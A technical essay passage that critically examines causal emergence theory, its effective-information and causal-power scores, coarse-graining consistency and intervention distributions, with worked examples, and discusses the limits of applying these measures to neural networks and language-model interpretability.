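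*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* uses total cholesterol as one of its examples, which comes from the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Total cholesterol is mainly the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. The paper describes a hypothetical study in which patients with a medium total are 20% less likely to develop heart disease. A medium total can consist of low HDL and high LDL, or of medium amounts of both, so a doctor can't use the 20% figure to predict what will happen to a patient whose total they bring to a medium level.

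Eberhardt's *Causal Macro Variables* concludes that total cholesterol is too coarse to count as a cause of heart disease, because it combines HDL and LDL, which have different effects. It proposes merging states that have the same causal effect, but not states whose merger would make an intervention ambiguous. Which states can be merged therefore depends on the effect under study. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* points out that total cholesterol would be a good variable for a disease that depended only on the total. Similarly, a grouping of a language model's internal states could be valid for explaining refusals but not grammar.

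Averaging is not always a problem. A referee for Eberhardt and Lee's paper noted in a published report that causal models can handle experimental units that respond differently to the same cause. Patients in a drug trial differ in this way, and the drug's average effect is still meaningful. It is much less meaningful if "the drug" is sometimes one substance and sometimes another, because then its effect depends on which substance the patient received.

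After coarse-graining, even the direction of causation can depend on which underlying variable is changed. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a model with four variables, in which *X*₁ influences *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ influences *X*₂. If an analyst replaces these with the average *X* and the average *Y*, raising the average *X* through *X*₁ changes the average *Y*, but raising it through *X*₂ does not. Changing the average *Y* through *Y*₂ also changes the average *X*, so neither average is simply the cause of the other.

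The same paper adds that people often make causal claims about such variables in real life, and that it is hard to find even a weak consistency condition that they meet. This is a reason to measure ambiguity instead of banning it. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), the analyst does this by assigning a probability to each way of carrying out a coarse intervention, then measuring how far the coarse model's predictions are from the results. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) also defines a stricter relation, under which a convenient choice of distribution cannot hide differences between the two models.

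### Coarse-graining before or after running the system

Eberhardt and Lee's other objection is that abstraction and marginalization do not commute, meaning that the order in which they are done can change the result. Abstraction here means coarse-graining, and marginalization means leaving out intermediate times, for example by recording the system only at every second step.

In the chain, the result depends on whether the analyst coarse-grains before or after running the system for two steps. If the analyst coarse-grains first, *A* leads to *c* with probability 1/2 at each step, so the probability of reaching *c* within two steps is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If the analyst runs the original system first, *a* and *b* both end up in *c*, so the coarse-grained probability is 1. Over two steps, EI is 0.14 bits if the analyst coarse-grains first and zero if the analyst runs the original system first,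 because every starting state has then led to *c*.

*Causal Emergence* attributes both problems to the theory's averaging steps and its use of a maximum-entropy distribution that does not come from the system itself. Both disappear when all the states in a group have the same probability of leading to any given group, because which of those states the system is in then makes no difference.

### Whether a low score is enough of a penalty

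One of the referees replied to the cholesterol case that combining two causes that counteract each other should produce less causal power. Mixing unlike causes makes the effects of the coarse state less predictable, which lowers determinism and therefore the score. So a search for the highest score should tend to avoid such groupings without a separate rule.

This works for the chain. The three-state description has an EI of 0.92 bits and a CP of 0.58, while merging *a* and *b* reduces both scores to 0.31, so the original description ranks higher under both versions of the theory. Merging *b* and *c* instead gives an unambiguous grouping, because both members lead to *c* and so stay in the group. But it scores 0, because both coarse states now lead to that group. Someone who chose a two-state description by score would therefore pick an ambiguous one.

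The penalty can also be too small to keep a bad grouping's score below the microscale's. Suppose three binary neurons each fire at the next step if neurons 1 and 2 both fire now. States 110 and 111 lead to 111, and the other six lead to 000. The natural coarse variable is "neurons 1 and 2 are both on", which gets a perfect CP of 1. If an analyst uses "all three are on" instead, setting the variable to "no" is ambiguous, because 110 leads to 111 and the other six "no" states lead to 000. CP is still 0.69, compared with 0.27 for the microscale, so the ambiguous variable looks like a large improvement on a complete description of the neurons. EI works better here because it falls from 0.81 bits for the microscale to 0.69 bits for the ambiguous variable.

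In other systems, an ambiguous grouping gets the highest score. Hoel's system has seven noisy states and an eighth that leads to itself. Suppose one of the noisy states is changed so that it leads to the eighth half the time and otherwise behaves as before. Merging all seven noisy states is then ambiguous, because the altered one often leads directly to the eighth state and the other six never do. Yet this grouping has an EI of 0.81 bits and a CP of 0.81, the highest values for any of the 4,140 possible groupings. No unambiguous grouping exceeds 0.70 bits of EI or a CP of 0.42.

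| System | Description | Ambiguous? | EI in bits | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state chain | All states separate | No | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| | *a* and *b* merged | Yes | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| | *b* and *c* merged | No | 0 | 0 |
| Three neurons that follow neurons 1 and 2 | All states separate | No | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| | "All three are on" | Yes | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| | "Neurons 1 and 2 are on" | No | 1 | 1 |
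| Eight noisy states, one of them altered | All states separate | No | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| | All seven noisy states merged | Yes | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| | The six unaltered states merged | No | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The noisy system also shows that an ambiguous description can be right on average. If an experimenter picks one of the seven states at random, the coarse model correctly predicts a 1/14 chance of moving to the eighth state, and it stays correct over later steps because the noise keeps reshuffling the seven. It fails only when the experimenter knows or controls which of the seven states they are setting. Interpretability researchers are usually in this position, because overwriting activations requires choosing specific values.

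The referee was therefore right that the score penalises mixing unlike causes, but the reward for removing noise and degeneracy can outweigh that penalty. The referee also called the theory "a bit mercenary" for considering only total causal power and ignoring what the variables mean, but did not see this as a fault in itself. That position is defensible if the aim is to measure how well a mechanism transmits information, but less so if the aim is to find variables that a researcher can set with a predictable result.

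### Dynamical consistency

A more direct solution is to require dynamical consistency, which excludes bad groupings before the rest are scored. For a transition matrix, this means any two states in a group must have the same total probability of moving to each group. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) states an equivalent condition: running the fine-grained system and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining and then running the coarse model. Mathematicians call this property lumpability.

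Consistency eliminates both of Eberhardt and Lee's problems and the need to choose weights. If the members' rows are identical after the columns are summed, any weighted average of them gives the same coarse row.

The merged states don't have to be identical in other respects. Hoel gives a version of the noisy system in which each of the seven states has different probabilities of leading to the others. None of them leads to the eighth, so merging them is still consistent. Doing so raises EI from 0.81 to 1 bit. The original three-neuron network and the two blocks of four states are also consistent, so Eberhardt and Lee's objections don't undermine every case of causal emergence.

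Hoel and colleagues have applied the requirement with varying strictness. Klein and Hoel compared where a random walker would probably be at each step on the fine-grained and coarse versions of a network. They tested 1,000 simulated networks, using the long-run weighting, and only four showed any discrepancy after 1,000 steps. But this long-run test is lenient. The three-state chain would pass it with *a* and *b* merged, even though the coarse model's first prediction is wrong for both states, because after 20 steps the model gives a probability of less than one in a million to still being in *A*, which agrees with the real system.

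Hoel's April 2025 preprint on Causal Emergence 2.0 uses a much stricter test. It starts a walker in every possible state, follows it for five steps, and discards any macroscale that shows a discrepancy. Merging *a* and *b* fails at the first step.

Jansma and Hoel dropped this filter in October 2025, based on a comparison whose data they did not show. They also write that Causal Emergence 2.0 negates earlier mathematical criticisms, such as Eberhardt and Lee's, because causal emergence no longer requires setting all states equally often. This change answers a criticism of the intervention distribution, but not the objection to merging states with different effects. The April version does answer that objection, because it discards the groupings that cause the problem, but the October version builds coarse matrices from any grouping, including ambiguous ones.

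How much the filter matters depends on the system. In the network whose neurons fire only if all three are firing, all 877 groupings in the emergent hierarchy are consistent, so the filter would remove nothing. In the network that follows neurons 1 and 2, the filter would remove the ambiguous variable "all three are on", which otherwise contributes 0.11 to the hierarchy. Hoel suggested in April that large, structured systems might always have some macroscale with a CP close to 1, especially if one relaxes the consistency requirement. If so, the filter could matter most in systems as large as neural networks, but the largest system in the October paper had 40 states.

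However, consistency cannot replace the score. Merging every state into one is always consistent. Merging *b* and *c* in the chain is also consistent, but no intervention makes any difference in the resulting description. Hoel similarly argues that theories that look only for consistent or self-contained macroscales identify appropriate compressions but do not measure what those compressions add to the causal account. A criterion of this kind needs the filter to exclude invalid levels and the score to rank the rest.

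### When a neural network learns the map

A large system has too many possible groupings to check them all, so some researchers train a neural network to find a good one. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes two examples, the Neural Information Squeezer and a later version, NIS+, which maximises effective information (EI) directly. Both learn to map fine-grained states to coarse variables and to predict how those variables change.

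Learning the coarse-graining and the coarse model together to maximize effective information (EI) can give a trivial answer. EI depends only on the coarse model's transition probabilities, so if nothing ties that model to the real system, training can produce a model in which every coarse state leads to itself. Such a model has the maximum EI for its number of states, whatever the real system does.

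Requiring the coarse model to predict the next coarse state correctly does not prevent a high effective information (EI) score for a description that contains no information about the system. Suppose the map turns every fine-grained state into the number 0, and the coarse model predicts that the number stays the same. The prediction is always right. EI is also high, because calculating it means setting the number to many different values, including ones the map never produces, and the model preserves each of them perfectly.

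The solution is to require the coarse description to predict the fine-grained states too. If φ is the map, *f* the coarse model and ψ a decoder that turns coarse values back into fine-grained ones, training looks for the highest EI of *f* subject to

‖*x*ₜ₊₁ − ψ(*f*(φ(*x*ₜ)))‖ ≤ ε

where *x*ₜ is the system's state at time *t* and ε is the permitted error. A map that turns everything into 0 fails unless the system hardly varies, because a single number cannot predict different next states. Liu and Zhang describe this accuracy requirement as a correction to the original theory, which maximised EI without checking whether the coarse dynamics matched the fine-grained ones. They argue that a usable coarse-graining needs to do well in both directions: the coarse model has to reproduce the coarse-grained dynamics, and coarse states have to be good enough stand-ins for the fine-grained states they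 summarise.

The requirement excludes the trivial maps only if the chosen ε is small enough, but an ε that is too small can also exclude good maps. In Hoel's system of two blocks of four states, the current block predicts the next state as well as the exact current state does, but a strict limit on absolute error would still reject the block description. A fairer test would compare the block description's error with the error of the best possible prediction from the fine-grained state.

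For neural networks, the result also depends on the error measure. The formula penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not the activation affects the output. The training objective of sparse autoencoders has the same limitation.

### Choosing which maps to permit

In the altered noisy system, the best grouping depends on which groupings the analyst permits, even though the system and the formulas stay the same. If the analyst permits every grouping, EI and CP are both highest when all seven noisy states are merged. If the analyst permits only consistent groupings, CP is highest when the six unaltered states are merged and the other two are left separate. EI is highest when those six are divided into two groups, which can be done in 31 ways, all with the same score.

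This fails the third demand on a criterion, that two people who ask the same question about the same network should get the same answer. Liu and Zhang acknowledge the dependence. They hold that optimisation can replace an arbitrary choice of perspective with a shared rule, but only for a given measure and set of constraints, and that no view of a system is best regardless of these. They add that several coarse-grainings may tie for the best score even when everything else is fixed.

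The choice of permitted maps doesn't have to be arbitrary. Researchers have good reason to require consistency, because an inconsistent description gives wrong predictions for at least some ways of setting its variables. But exact consistency is hard to achieve in a large network with continuous activations, so they would need an approximate version. Liu and Zhang's version requires them to specify which fine-grained states to check, how to measure the distance between the two results, and how large a distance to accept. They must also decide whether the map may combine only whole neurons, arbitrary directions in activation space, or any function of the activations. The last option is permissive enough to cause problems for causal abstraction too. Neither EI nor CP can settle these questions, because researchers must answer them before they have a coarse matrix to score.

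## How the choice of intervention distribution changes the result

Before calculating a score from a coarse transition matrix, an analyst has to decide how often to set the system to each of its states. These frequencies are the intervention distribution, and the theory of causal emergence uses the same frequency for every state within a level. In 2017, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the theory's main result depends entirely on this convention.

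### Two experiments on one network

Aaronson's example has the same structure as the network of three neurons in which 111 leads to itself and the other seven states lead to 000. An experimenter who follows the theory sets the network to 111 on one run in eight to score the neurons, but on half of the runs to score the coarse variable "all on", whose values are "yes" and "no". The effective information (EI) scores, 0.54 bits for the neurons and 1 bit for the coarse variable, therefore come from two different experiments.

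The next state of this network depends only on whether the experimenter chose 111. If they choose it with probability *p*, the intervention and its effect share

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information, whether one describes the states as eight firing patterns or as "yes" and "no". With *p* = 1/8, both descriptions get 0.54 bits. With *p* = 1/2, both get 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher only if *p* changes along with the description.

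Aaronson accepts that higher-level causes can explain events, as when an itch explains why someone scratches their nose. He disputes whether EI reveals causal information at the coarse level that the fine-grained description lacks.

### The data-processing inequality

Suppose an experimenter draws a fine-grained state *C* from some distribution and the system moves to state *E*. Coarse-graining turns *C* into a coarse cause *A*, and *E* into a coarse effect *B*. The distributions at the two levels then match, because each coarse state occurs as often as its members do in total. Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, by a standard theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Therefore *I*(*A*; *B*) cannot exceed *I*(*C*; *E*).

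The amount lost is

*I*(*C*; *E*) − *I*(*A*; *B*) = *I*(*C*; *E* | *A*) + *I*(*A*; *E* | *B*)

where *I*(*C*; *E* | *A*) is what the exact starting state adds to a prediction of the next state for someone who already knows the starting group. *I*(*A*; *E* | *B*) is what the starting group reveals about which member of the final group the system reached. Neither can be negative, so the best a coarse description can do is draw level. Aaronson's informal version is that anyone who knows the exact state can work out the coarse one, but not the other way round.

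For the three neurons, nothing is lost, because the seven "no" states all have the same effect and the network can reach only one member of each final group. This counts in favour of the coarse description, which needs only two states to do what the other does with eight.

Merging states with different effects loses information, but EI can still rise if the states at each level are weighted equally. In the altered noisy system, where one of the seven noisy states leads to the eighth half the time, merging all seven raises EI from 0.57 to 0.81 bits with equal weights at each level. With matched weights (1/8 for each fine-grained state and 7/8 for the merged group), the information falls from 0.57 to 0.37 bits. The lost 0.20 bits are the information an experimenter gains from knowing whether they set the altered state or one of the other six.

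### Hoel's case for separate weights at each level

Hoel has defended equal weights at every level since 2017, and the arguments are stronger than a charge of arbitrary normalisation suggests.

One example is a light switch that controls a bulb. If the weights for "up" and "down" had to come from a finer level, an electrician would need to count the arrangements of atoms that make up each position. If seven times as many arrangements counted as "down", a perfect switch would score 0.54 bits instead of 1. In the discussion under Aaronson's post, Hoel made the same argument about a neuroscientist who wants to know how much a drug weakens one neuron's effect on another. The neuroscientist compares firing with not firing and has no reason to count the subatomic states that make up each.

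Another argument is that causal structure should not depend on how often things happen to occur. *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) points out that a switch's power over its bulb would otherwise depend on the habits of the person in the house. If the switch were up 1% of the time, it would score 0.08 bits. The three-neuron network stays in 000 or 111 for good after one step, so someone who only watched it would see no variation and measure 0 bits, even though setting it to 111 makes a lasting difference.

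Jansma and Hoel therefore propose running the equivalent of a randomised controlled trial at each scale. They argue that coarse weights derived from the fine-grained ones would only record what happened in a microscale experiment.

These are good reasons not to use observed frequencies, or to let the number of atoms determine how often to flip a switch, but the distributions can be matched without doing either. An experimenter can run the trial at the coarse level and then describe the same runs in more detail. Suppose they set the three neurons to 111 on 700 runs and to each of the other seven states on 100 runs. "Yes" and "no" then occur equally often, as a randomised trial of the coarse variable requires, and EI is 1 bit. Analysing the same 1,400 runs neuron by neuron also gives 1 bit. Aaronson made essentially this reply, and Hoel agreed that the neurons would score 1 bit under the coarse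 distribution.

Hoel also replied that the data-processing inequality no more rules out causal emergence than it rules out error-correcting codes. The inequality indeed does not apply when the two levels have different distributions, but the comparison with codes is less helpful to the theory. A code works by using some of a channel's inputs more often than others, and the channel's capacity is already the maximum over all such choices. Will, a commenter on Aaronson's post, noted that giving each level its best distribution would restore the inequality. The three-neuron network has a capacity of 1 bit at either level, and the coarse states only make that capacity easy to reach with equal weights.

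A narrower defence survives. An experimenter who has a list of eight states but doesn't know what they do has no reason to favour 111. EI measures how much difference an uninformed choice from that list makes on average, and an uninformed choice between "yes" and "no" makes a bigger difference. A referee for Eberhardt and Lee's paper took a similar view. The referee called the interventions at the two levels "incompatible" but saw nothing wrong with that, as long as the aim is to study a mechanism's intrinsic nature rather than a system's actual activity.

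### How the list of states sets the weights

If EI measures an uninformed choice from a list of states, the score depends on how the analyst groups the states in the list. In Will's example, a wire switches a device on or off. Four voltages always turn it off and four others always turn it on, so EI is 1 bit. Merging the four "on" voltages into two pairs leaves six states, only two of which turn the device on, and EI falls to 0.92 bits. Merging the "off" voltages into pairs as well brings EI back to 1 bit. The wire works the same way in every case, and the information would stay at 1 bit if each merged state kept the combined weight of its voltages.

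Will added that equal weights can encourage an analyst to ignore the part of a system that most needs attention. Suppose the wire also has four intermediate voltages, which turn the device on 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. With all twelve voltages separate, EI is 0.72 bits. Merging the four intermediate voltages raises it to 0.89 bits, because the uncertain region now counts as one state out of nine instead of four out of twelve. An engineer with a fault in that region would want to look at it more closely. With matched weights, merging them reduces EI from 0.72 to 0.67 bits.

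Adding irrelevant detail can also remove causal emergence. Suppose 111 has seven versions whose differences don't affect the neurons. There are now fourteen fine-grained states, so setting each equally often means choosing "all on" half the time. The fine-grained EI rises to 1 bit, the same as for the coarse variable, even though the neurons affect each other as before.

### Maximum-entropy interventions

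*A Law of Emergence* proposes maximum-entropy interventions, which spread each coarse intervention evenly over the fine-grained states that realise it. These interventions specify exactly what an experimenter does to the neurons, and the experimenter could also use the resulting distribution to score both levels. However, the paper proposes making the coarse states equally likely at each scale, so the fine-grained distribution changes from one scale to the next, which is the mismatch Aaronson objected to.

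The paper applies the method to the Ising model, a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. On a grid of 64 by 64 spins, EI per block rose from 0.03 bits for single spins to 1.46 bits for blocks of 16 by 16, then fell to 1.08 bits for blocks of 32 by 32. The paper interprets this as evidence that causal power is greatest at a middle scale. But the result also depends on scoring one block at a time, because the grid contains 4,096 single spins and only 16 blocks of 16 by 16. Multiplying EI per block by the number of blocks gives 121 bits for single spins, 202 for blocks of 2 by 2 and 23 for blocks of 16 by 16. This total is crude because it ignores interactions between blocks, but it peaks at a smaller block size than EI per block does.

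### A dozen measures under three distributions

Comolatti and Hoel tried to show that causal emergence doesn't depend on any one distribution by testing their dozen or so measures of causation under three distributions. The first weights states by how often the system visits them in the long run, the second weights all states equally, and the third is local, covering only states close to the current one, such as those that differ from it by a single bit.

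They prefer local interventions because weighting all possibilities equally can give absurd results. If a friend forgets to water a plant and it dies, the friend's inaction seems to be the cause. But the plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so with equal weights, the Queen's inaction counts as a cause as much as the friend's does. Neural networks raise a similar problem, since weighting all activations equally would include many that no real input produces.

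Comolatti and Hoel found that every measure sometimes favours the coarse description, and the choice of distribution made little difference to this result. The one exception they report is average EI under the observed frequencies, where it equals ordinary mutual information. They give this exception little weight, arguing that mutual information is not generally regarded as a measure of causation.

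The data-processing inequality implies a wider exception, which is that average EI cannot be higher for the groups than for the states when the weights at the two levels match. Equal weights match in the main version of the model because each of the two groups has eight states, so setting all 16 states equally often sets each group half the time. They don't match in another version, which has groups of 13 and 3. When the noise within those groups is at its maximum, equal weights at each level give 0.70 bits for the states and 1 bit for the groups. Matched weights give 0.70 bits for both, so the apparent gain comes entirely from the mismatch.

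Comolatti and Hoel also count gains for individual transitions, which are easier to find than gains in the average. Suppose 16 states form two groups of eight, and each state leads to its own main successor with probability 0.65 and to each of the other seven states in that successor's group with probability 0.05. A main transition contributes 3.38 bits and a rare one −0.32 bits, while each transition in the coarse description, which tracks only the groups, contributes 1 bit. The coarse description therefore shows a gain over the rare transitions, even though the fine-grained description averages 2.08 bits.

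Local interventions can bring back the mismatch in a less obvious way. If the three neurons are in state 000, flipping at most one of them gives 000, 100, 010 or 001. All four lead to 000, so these interventions give 0 bits of information. The coarse variable has only two values, so local interventions on it cover both and give 1 bit. But changing that variable from "no" to "yes" means switching on all three neurons at once, which is not a local intervention at the level of individual neurons.

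This does not affect every measure in the comparison. Some of the others, including Ellery Eells's, do rise under matched weights. Eells's measure, averaged over a system's transitions, gives the version of the CP score that Hoel calculates directly from sufficiency and necessity.

### Causal Emergence 2.0 under matched weights

Hoel still recommends equal weights at each level but, like Jansma and Hoel, argues that the revised theory does not need them. Part of the evidence is the system of two blocks of four states, where the CP score rises even though the distributions match.

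We can test both versions of CP on the three-neuron network. Each cell of the table gives the value for the neurons first, then the value for "all on".

| Intervention distribution | Information in bits | CP from entropies | CP from sufficiency and necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights at each level | 0.54 → 1 | 0.18 → 1 | 0.25 → 1 |
| Matched, all eight states equally often | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.18 → 0.54 | 0.25 → 1 |
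| Matched, 111 half the time, the rest equally often | 1 → 1 | 0.33 → 1 | 0.77 → 1 |
| Matched, only 000 and 111, half the time each | 1 → 1 | 0.33 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

The entropy-based score rises in every row, as expected from Hoel's claim. But with matched weights the information stays the same, so the whole gain comes from dividing by a smaller log₂ *n*, as it does for the two blocks. In 2017, Greg Ver Steeg, another commenter on Aaronson's post, proposed a score of this kind as a measure of efficiency. It divides the capacity at each level by the logarithm of the number of states, which gives 1/3 for the neurons and 1 for the coarse variable.

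The version based on plain sufficiency and necessity has no such divisor. In the system of three neurons, its gain comes entirely from necessity, because every state is already fully sufficient for its successor. When all eight states are equally likely, state 010 has a necessity of only 1/7 for 000, because six other states also lead there. After the merger, those six no longer count as alternatives to 010. The only alternative left is "all on", which never leads to 000, so necessity rises to 1. In the system of two blocks, most of the gain comes from sufficiency, which rises from 0.25 to 1, while necessity rises from 0.89 to 1. This raises the score from 0.14 to 1, while the information stays at 1 bit.

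This version doesn't automatically reward coarse descriptions. If eight states each lead to all eight with equal probability, dividing them into two groups of four raises sufficiency from 1/8 to 1/2 but lowers necessity from 7/8 to 1/2, so the score is 0 at both levels. A higher score at the coarse level therefore means that the coarse states have more reliable and more exclusive effects than the fine-grained ones.

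Jansma and Hoel are right that causal emergence in the new theory does not require weighting all states equally, but whether a particular system shows a gain can still depend on the weights. The last row of the table is one of the distributions the network could show if left to run, because the network always ends up in 000 or 111. The version based on sufficiency and necessity finds no causal emergence there. The entropy-based version does, but only because the *n* in log₂ *n* includes six states that never occur. If *n* counts just the two states in use, CP is 1 at both levels. The size of the gain can also vary widely. With sufficiency and necessity, it is 0.75 when all eight states are equally likely and 0.23 when 111 occurs half the time.

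CP can also rise when the coarse description loses information. With matched weights, the entropy-based version rises whenever the fraction of information kept is greater than the logarithm of the number of coarse states divided by the logarithm of the number of fine states. Going from eight states to two, that threshold is 1/3, so an analyst can discard almost two thirds of the information and still report causal emergence. In the altered noisy system, merging the seven noisy states under matched weights reduces the information from 0.57 to 0.37 bits, but entropy-based CP rises from 0.19 to 0.37. The version based on sufficiency and necessity rises from 0.16 to 0.81.

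A higher CP is evidence that a description uses its states economically, or that its states have more dependable effects on each other. Testing whether the description also gives an experimenter as much control requires comparing the mutual information at both levels under the same distribution. In the altered system, an experimenter using the fine-grained description can choose the one noisy state that leads to the eighth state half the time, while an experimenter using the merged description can only choose "one of the seven", which leads there one time in fourteen.

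## Applying effective information to neurons, features and circuits

Researchers have rarely applied effective information (EI) to real neural networks. The most direct attempt is *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (Marrow, Michaud and Hoel, 2020), which measured EI between the layers of small classifiers during training. It covered only one level of description, the neurons, so its results can't show whether another level would have higher EI.

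### EI during training

The team set all the neurons in a layer to random values, independently and at the same time, and recorded the activations in the next layer. They divided each neuron's range into equal bins to convert continuous activations into discrete states. EI was the mutual information between the joint states of the two layers.

One network learned to identify three species of iris from four measurements of the flower, using the standard Iris dataset. Its layers had 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The other learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. To reduce the computation needed for EI, the team shrank the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 5 by 5 and used only the digits 0 to 4. They trained each network three times from different starting weights and used 10 million random settings to calculate EI.

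For a single connection between two neurons, EI rises with the weight up to a peak, then falls. With a sigmoid activation function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the peak is at a weight of about 2.7. At much larger weights, most inputs push the second neuron close to 1, so its activation carries little information about the first. Marrow and colleagues conclude that the largest weights in a network may not be the most causally important.

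EI changed most when the network's error was falling fastest, and it was generally flat once the network began to overfit. This is partly expected, because a layer's EI depends only on its weights, which tend to change little once training has levelled off. Adding redundant hidden layers to the MNIST network did not affect its accuracy, and the EI of the extra layers hardly changed during training.

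The team also split EI into sensitivity and degeneracy. Sensitivity is the sum of the information each connection transmits when only its input neuron is randomised. Degeneracy is sensitivity minus EI, which they interpret as information lost because connections overlap. In many hidden and output layers, sensitivity increased first and degeneracy later. The MNIST layers also moved further apart on these two measures than the Iris layers, which the team attributes to MNIST being the harder task.

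This degeneracy differs from degeneracy in the theory of causal emergence, and it can be positive even when no information is lost. Suppose one neuron with eight equally likely states sends an exact copy of its value to two neurons in the next layer. Each connection transmits 3 bits, so sensitivity is 6 bits. EI is only 3 bits, because the second copy adds no information to the first. The formula gives 3 bits of degeneracy, although the state the experimenter set can be recovered exactly from either copy. In the networks the team trained, every neuron sends its value to several others, so the reported degeneracy may combine lost information with information counted more than once.

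The same double counting affects their measure of joint effects, which subtracts the total for individual connections from EI. They interpret a negative result to mean that the joint effects are mostly noise, but the copying neuron has no noise and scores −3 bits. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids the problem by measuring how much information each input gives about all the outputs together. The paper proves that the difference is then never negative in a system with discrete states.

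### The cost of estimating EI

Measuring EI takes a lot of computation because it depends on joint states, whose number grows exponentially with the width of a layer. A supplement to the preprint of the same study reports tests on layers of up to six neurons, with eight bins per neuron. The estimates levelled off by 10 million samples. Six neurons have 8⁶ = 262,144 joint states, so each state came up about 38 times on average.

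EI is much harder to estimate for the first layer of the MNIST network. Even with two bins per neuron, its 25 neurons have about 34 million joint states, more than the number of samples. With eight bins, nearly every sample would be the only one in its state. Counting joint states would then make the input state appear to determine the next layer completely, whether or not it did, and the estimated EI would equal the entropy of the outputs. The team notes that wider layers may need many more samples, but the problem is severe for any layer of practical size. A layer of 512 neurons with eight bins each has about 10⁴⁶² joint states.

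Searching for the best coarse-graining also takes a lot of computation. Ten on/off neurons have only 1,024 joint states, but there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to divide those states into just two groups. Anyone applying the theory to a language model would therefore have to start from a short list of candidates, such as a trained dictionary of features, and could not claim that the best level on the list was the best of all possible levels.

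### Continuous activations have no natural range

For continuous activations, EI also depends on choices that the theory doesn't settle. A deterministic layer with perfectly precise activations could transmit unlimited information, because an observer could recover the input to any number of decimal places. Dividing the activations into bins makes EI finite, but the result then depends on the number of bins. A connection that copies a value exactly transmits 3 bits with 8 bins and 8 bits with 256.

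Marrow and colleagues found that the number of bins changed the height of their effective information curves but not the shape, so an analyst can safely track one network through training with a fixed number of bins. Comparing neurons with features is harder, because the analyst has to decide how many bins to give a feature relative to a neuron.

The result also depends on the range that the bins cover. In the study, a ReLU connection transmits the most information at a weight of exactly 1. A ReLU never levels off for large positive inputs, so the decline above 1 probably comes from the limits of the bins. If the bins for both neurons cover the same range, a weight of 2 pushes half of the outputs past the top bin.

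The other common solution is to assume some noise. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) treats a neural network's output as the centre of a bell curve whose width is the network's average prediction error. If a neuron multiplies its input by *w*, the experimenter sets that input evenly between −*L* and *L*, and the noise has a small standard deviation σ, then

EI ≈ log₂(2*L*|*w*| / (σ√(2π*e*)))

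With *L* = 10, *w* = 1 and σ = 0.1, this gives 5.6 bits. Doubling *L* to 20 gives 6.6 bits, although the neuron works exactly as before. In a layer of 512 such neurons, doubling the range adds 512 bits.

Zhang and Liu (2022) acknowledge in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* that EI grows without limit as *L* increases. They therefore divide EI by the number of variables at each level and subtract one average from the other, which cancels *L* only if *L* means the same thing at both levels. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) restricts the permitted coarse-grainings for this reason. The problem is serious for features because their units are arbitrary. A researcher can double all of a feature's activations and halve the length of its direction without changing the reconstruction. But this also doubles the noise in the feature's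 value, so a fixed range from −*L* to *L* contains half as many distinguishable values, and the feature's EI falls by one bit.

The noise assumption causes a further problem when the neural network is itself the system under study. Zhang and Liu use a network to model something else, such as a vibrating spring, so the network makes prediction errors that they can measure. An exact description of a trained layer's neurons makes no errors, so its σ is zero and its score under this version of EI is infinite. It would therefore score higher than every feature-based description that has any error.

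*Causal Geometry* (2020) defines EI over the range of interventions that an experimenter can perform or model, and treats the best description as a match between the system's behaviour and those capabilities. This is better justified than choosing *L* by convention, but two researchers with different tools could correctly reach different answers about the same network.

Using the numbers stored on a computer doesn't remove the choice either. A 16-bit activation has finitely many possible values, so the original definition of EI applies to it without bins or noise. But in the common half-precision format, nearly half of those values lie between −1 and 1, even though the format extends past 65,000 in both directions. Setting the activation to each possible value equally often is therefore very different from covering the range evenly.

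### Work on language models

There appears to be no published study that uses EI to compare neurons with features in a language model. The closest work is by Krasnovsky (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, who proposes a score for whether a circuit is working coherently on a particular input. Part of the score is the EI of the whole circuit, from its inputs to its outputs, minus the total EI of its nodes. Each EI value is an approximation that treats the components as linear:

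½ log det(*I* + α*J*ᵀ*J*)

Here *J* is a matrix of how strongly each output responds to each input, *I* is the identity matrix, and α is the assumed signal-to-noise ratio. Krasnovsky tested the score on an artificial six-node circuit, where it fell as noise increased, and left tests on language models for future work.

Those tests would probably expose a weakness in the formula. Suppose a circuit consists of two nodes in a row, each of which passes on a single number unchanged. With α = 1, each node has an EI of 0.5 bits, and so does the whole circuit. Subtracting the nodes' total from the circuit's EI gives −0.5 bits, which the score counts as zero even though the circuit works perfectly. In the artificial test, Krasnovsky's code compares the circuit with two parallel branches instead of with its nodes. Two identical branches that each pass on the same number have an EI of 1.16 bits together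 but 1 bit when counted separately, so the score can be positive simply because the circuit does the same thing twice.

Other recent studies address different questions. *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models* (2024) compares single tokens with whole sequences. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) learn a few high-level variables from a model's hidden states, but they judge these variables by whether they predict their own future and the model's behaviour. Other researchers measure emergence from observed activity instead of interventions. Riedl and Rosas (2026) review research of this kind on attention heads in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, and Rajpal and Goodman (2026) study a small recurrent network this way in *Emergent Generalization by Representation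 Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*.

### Where a gain can come from in a deterministic layer

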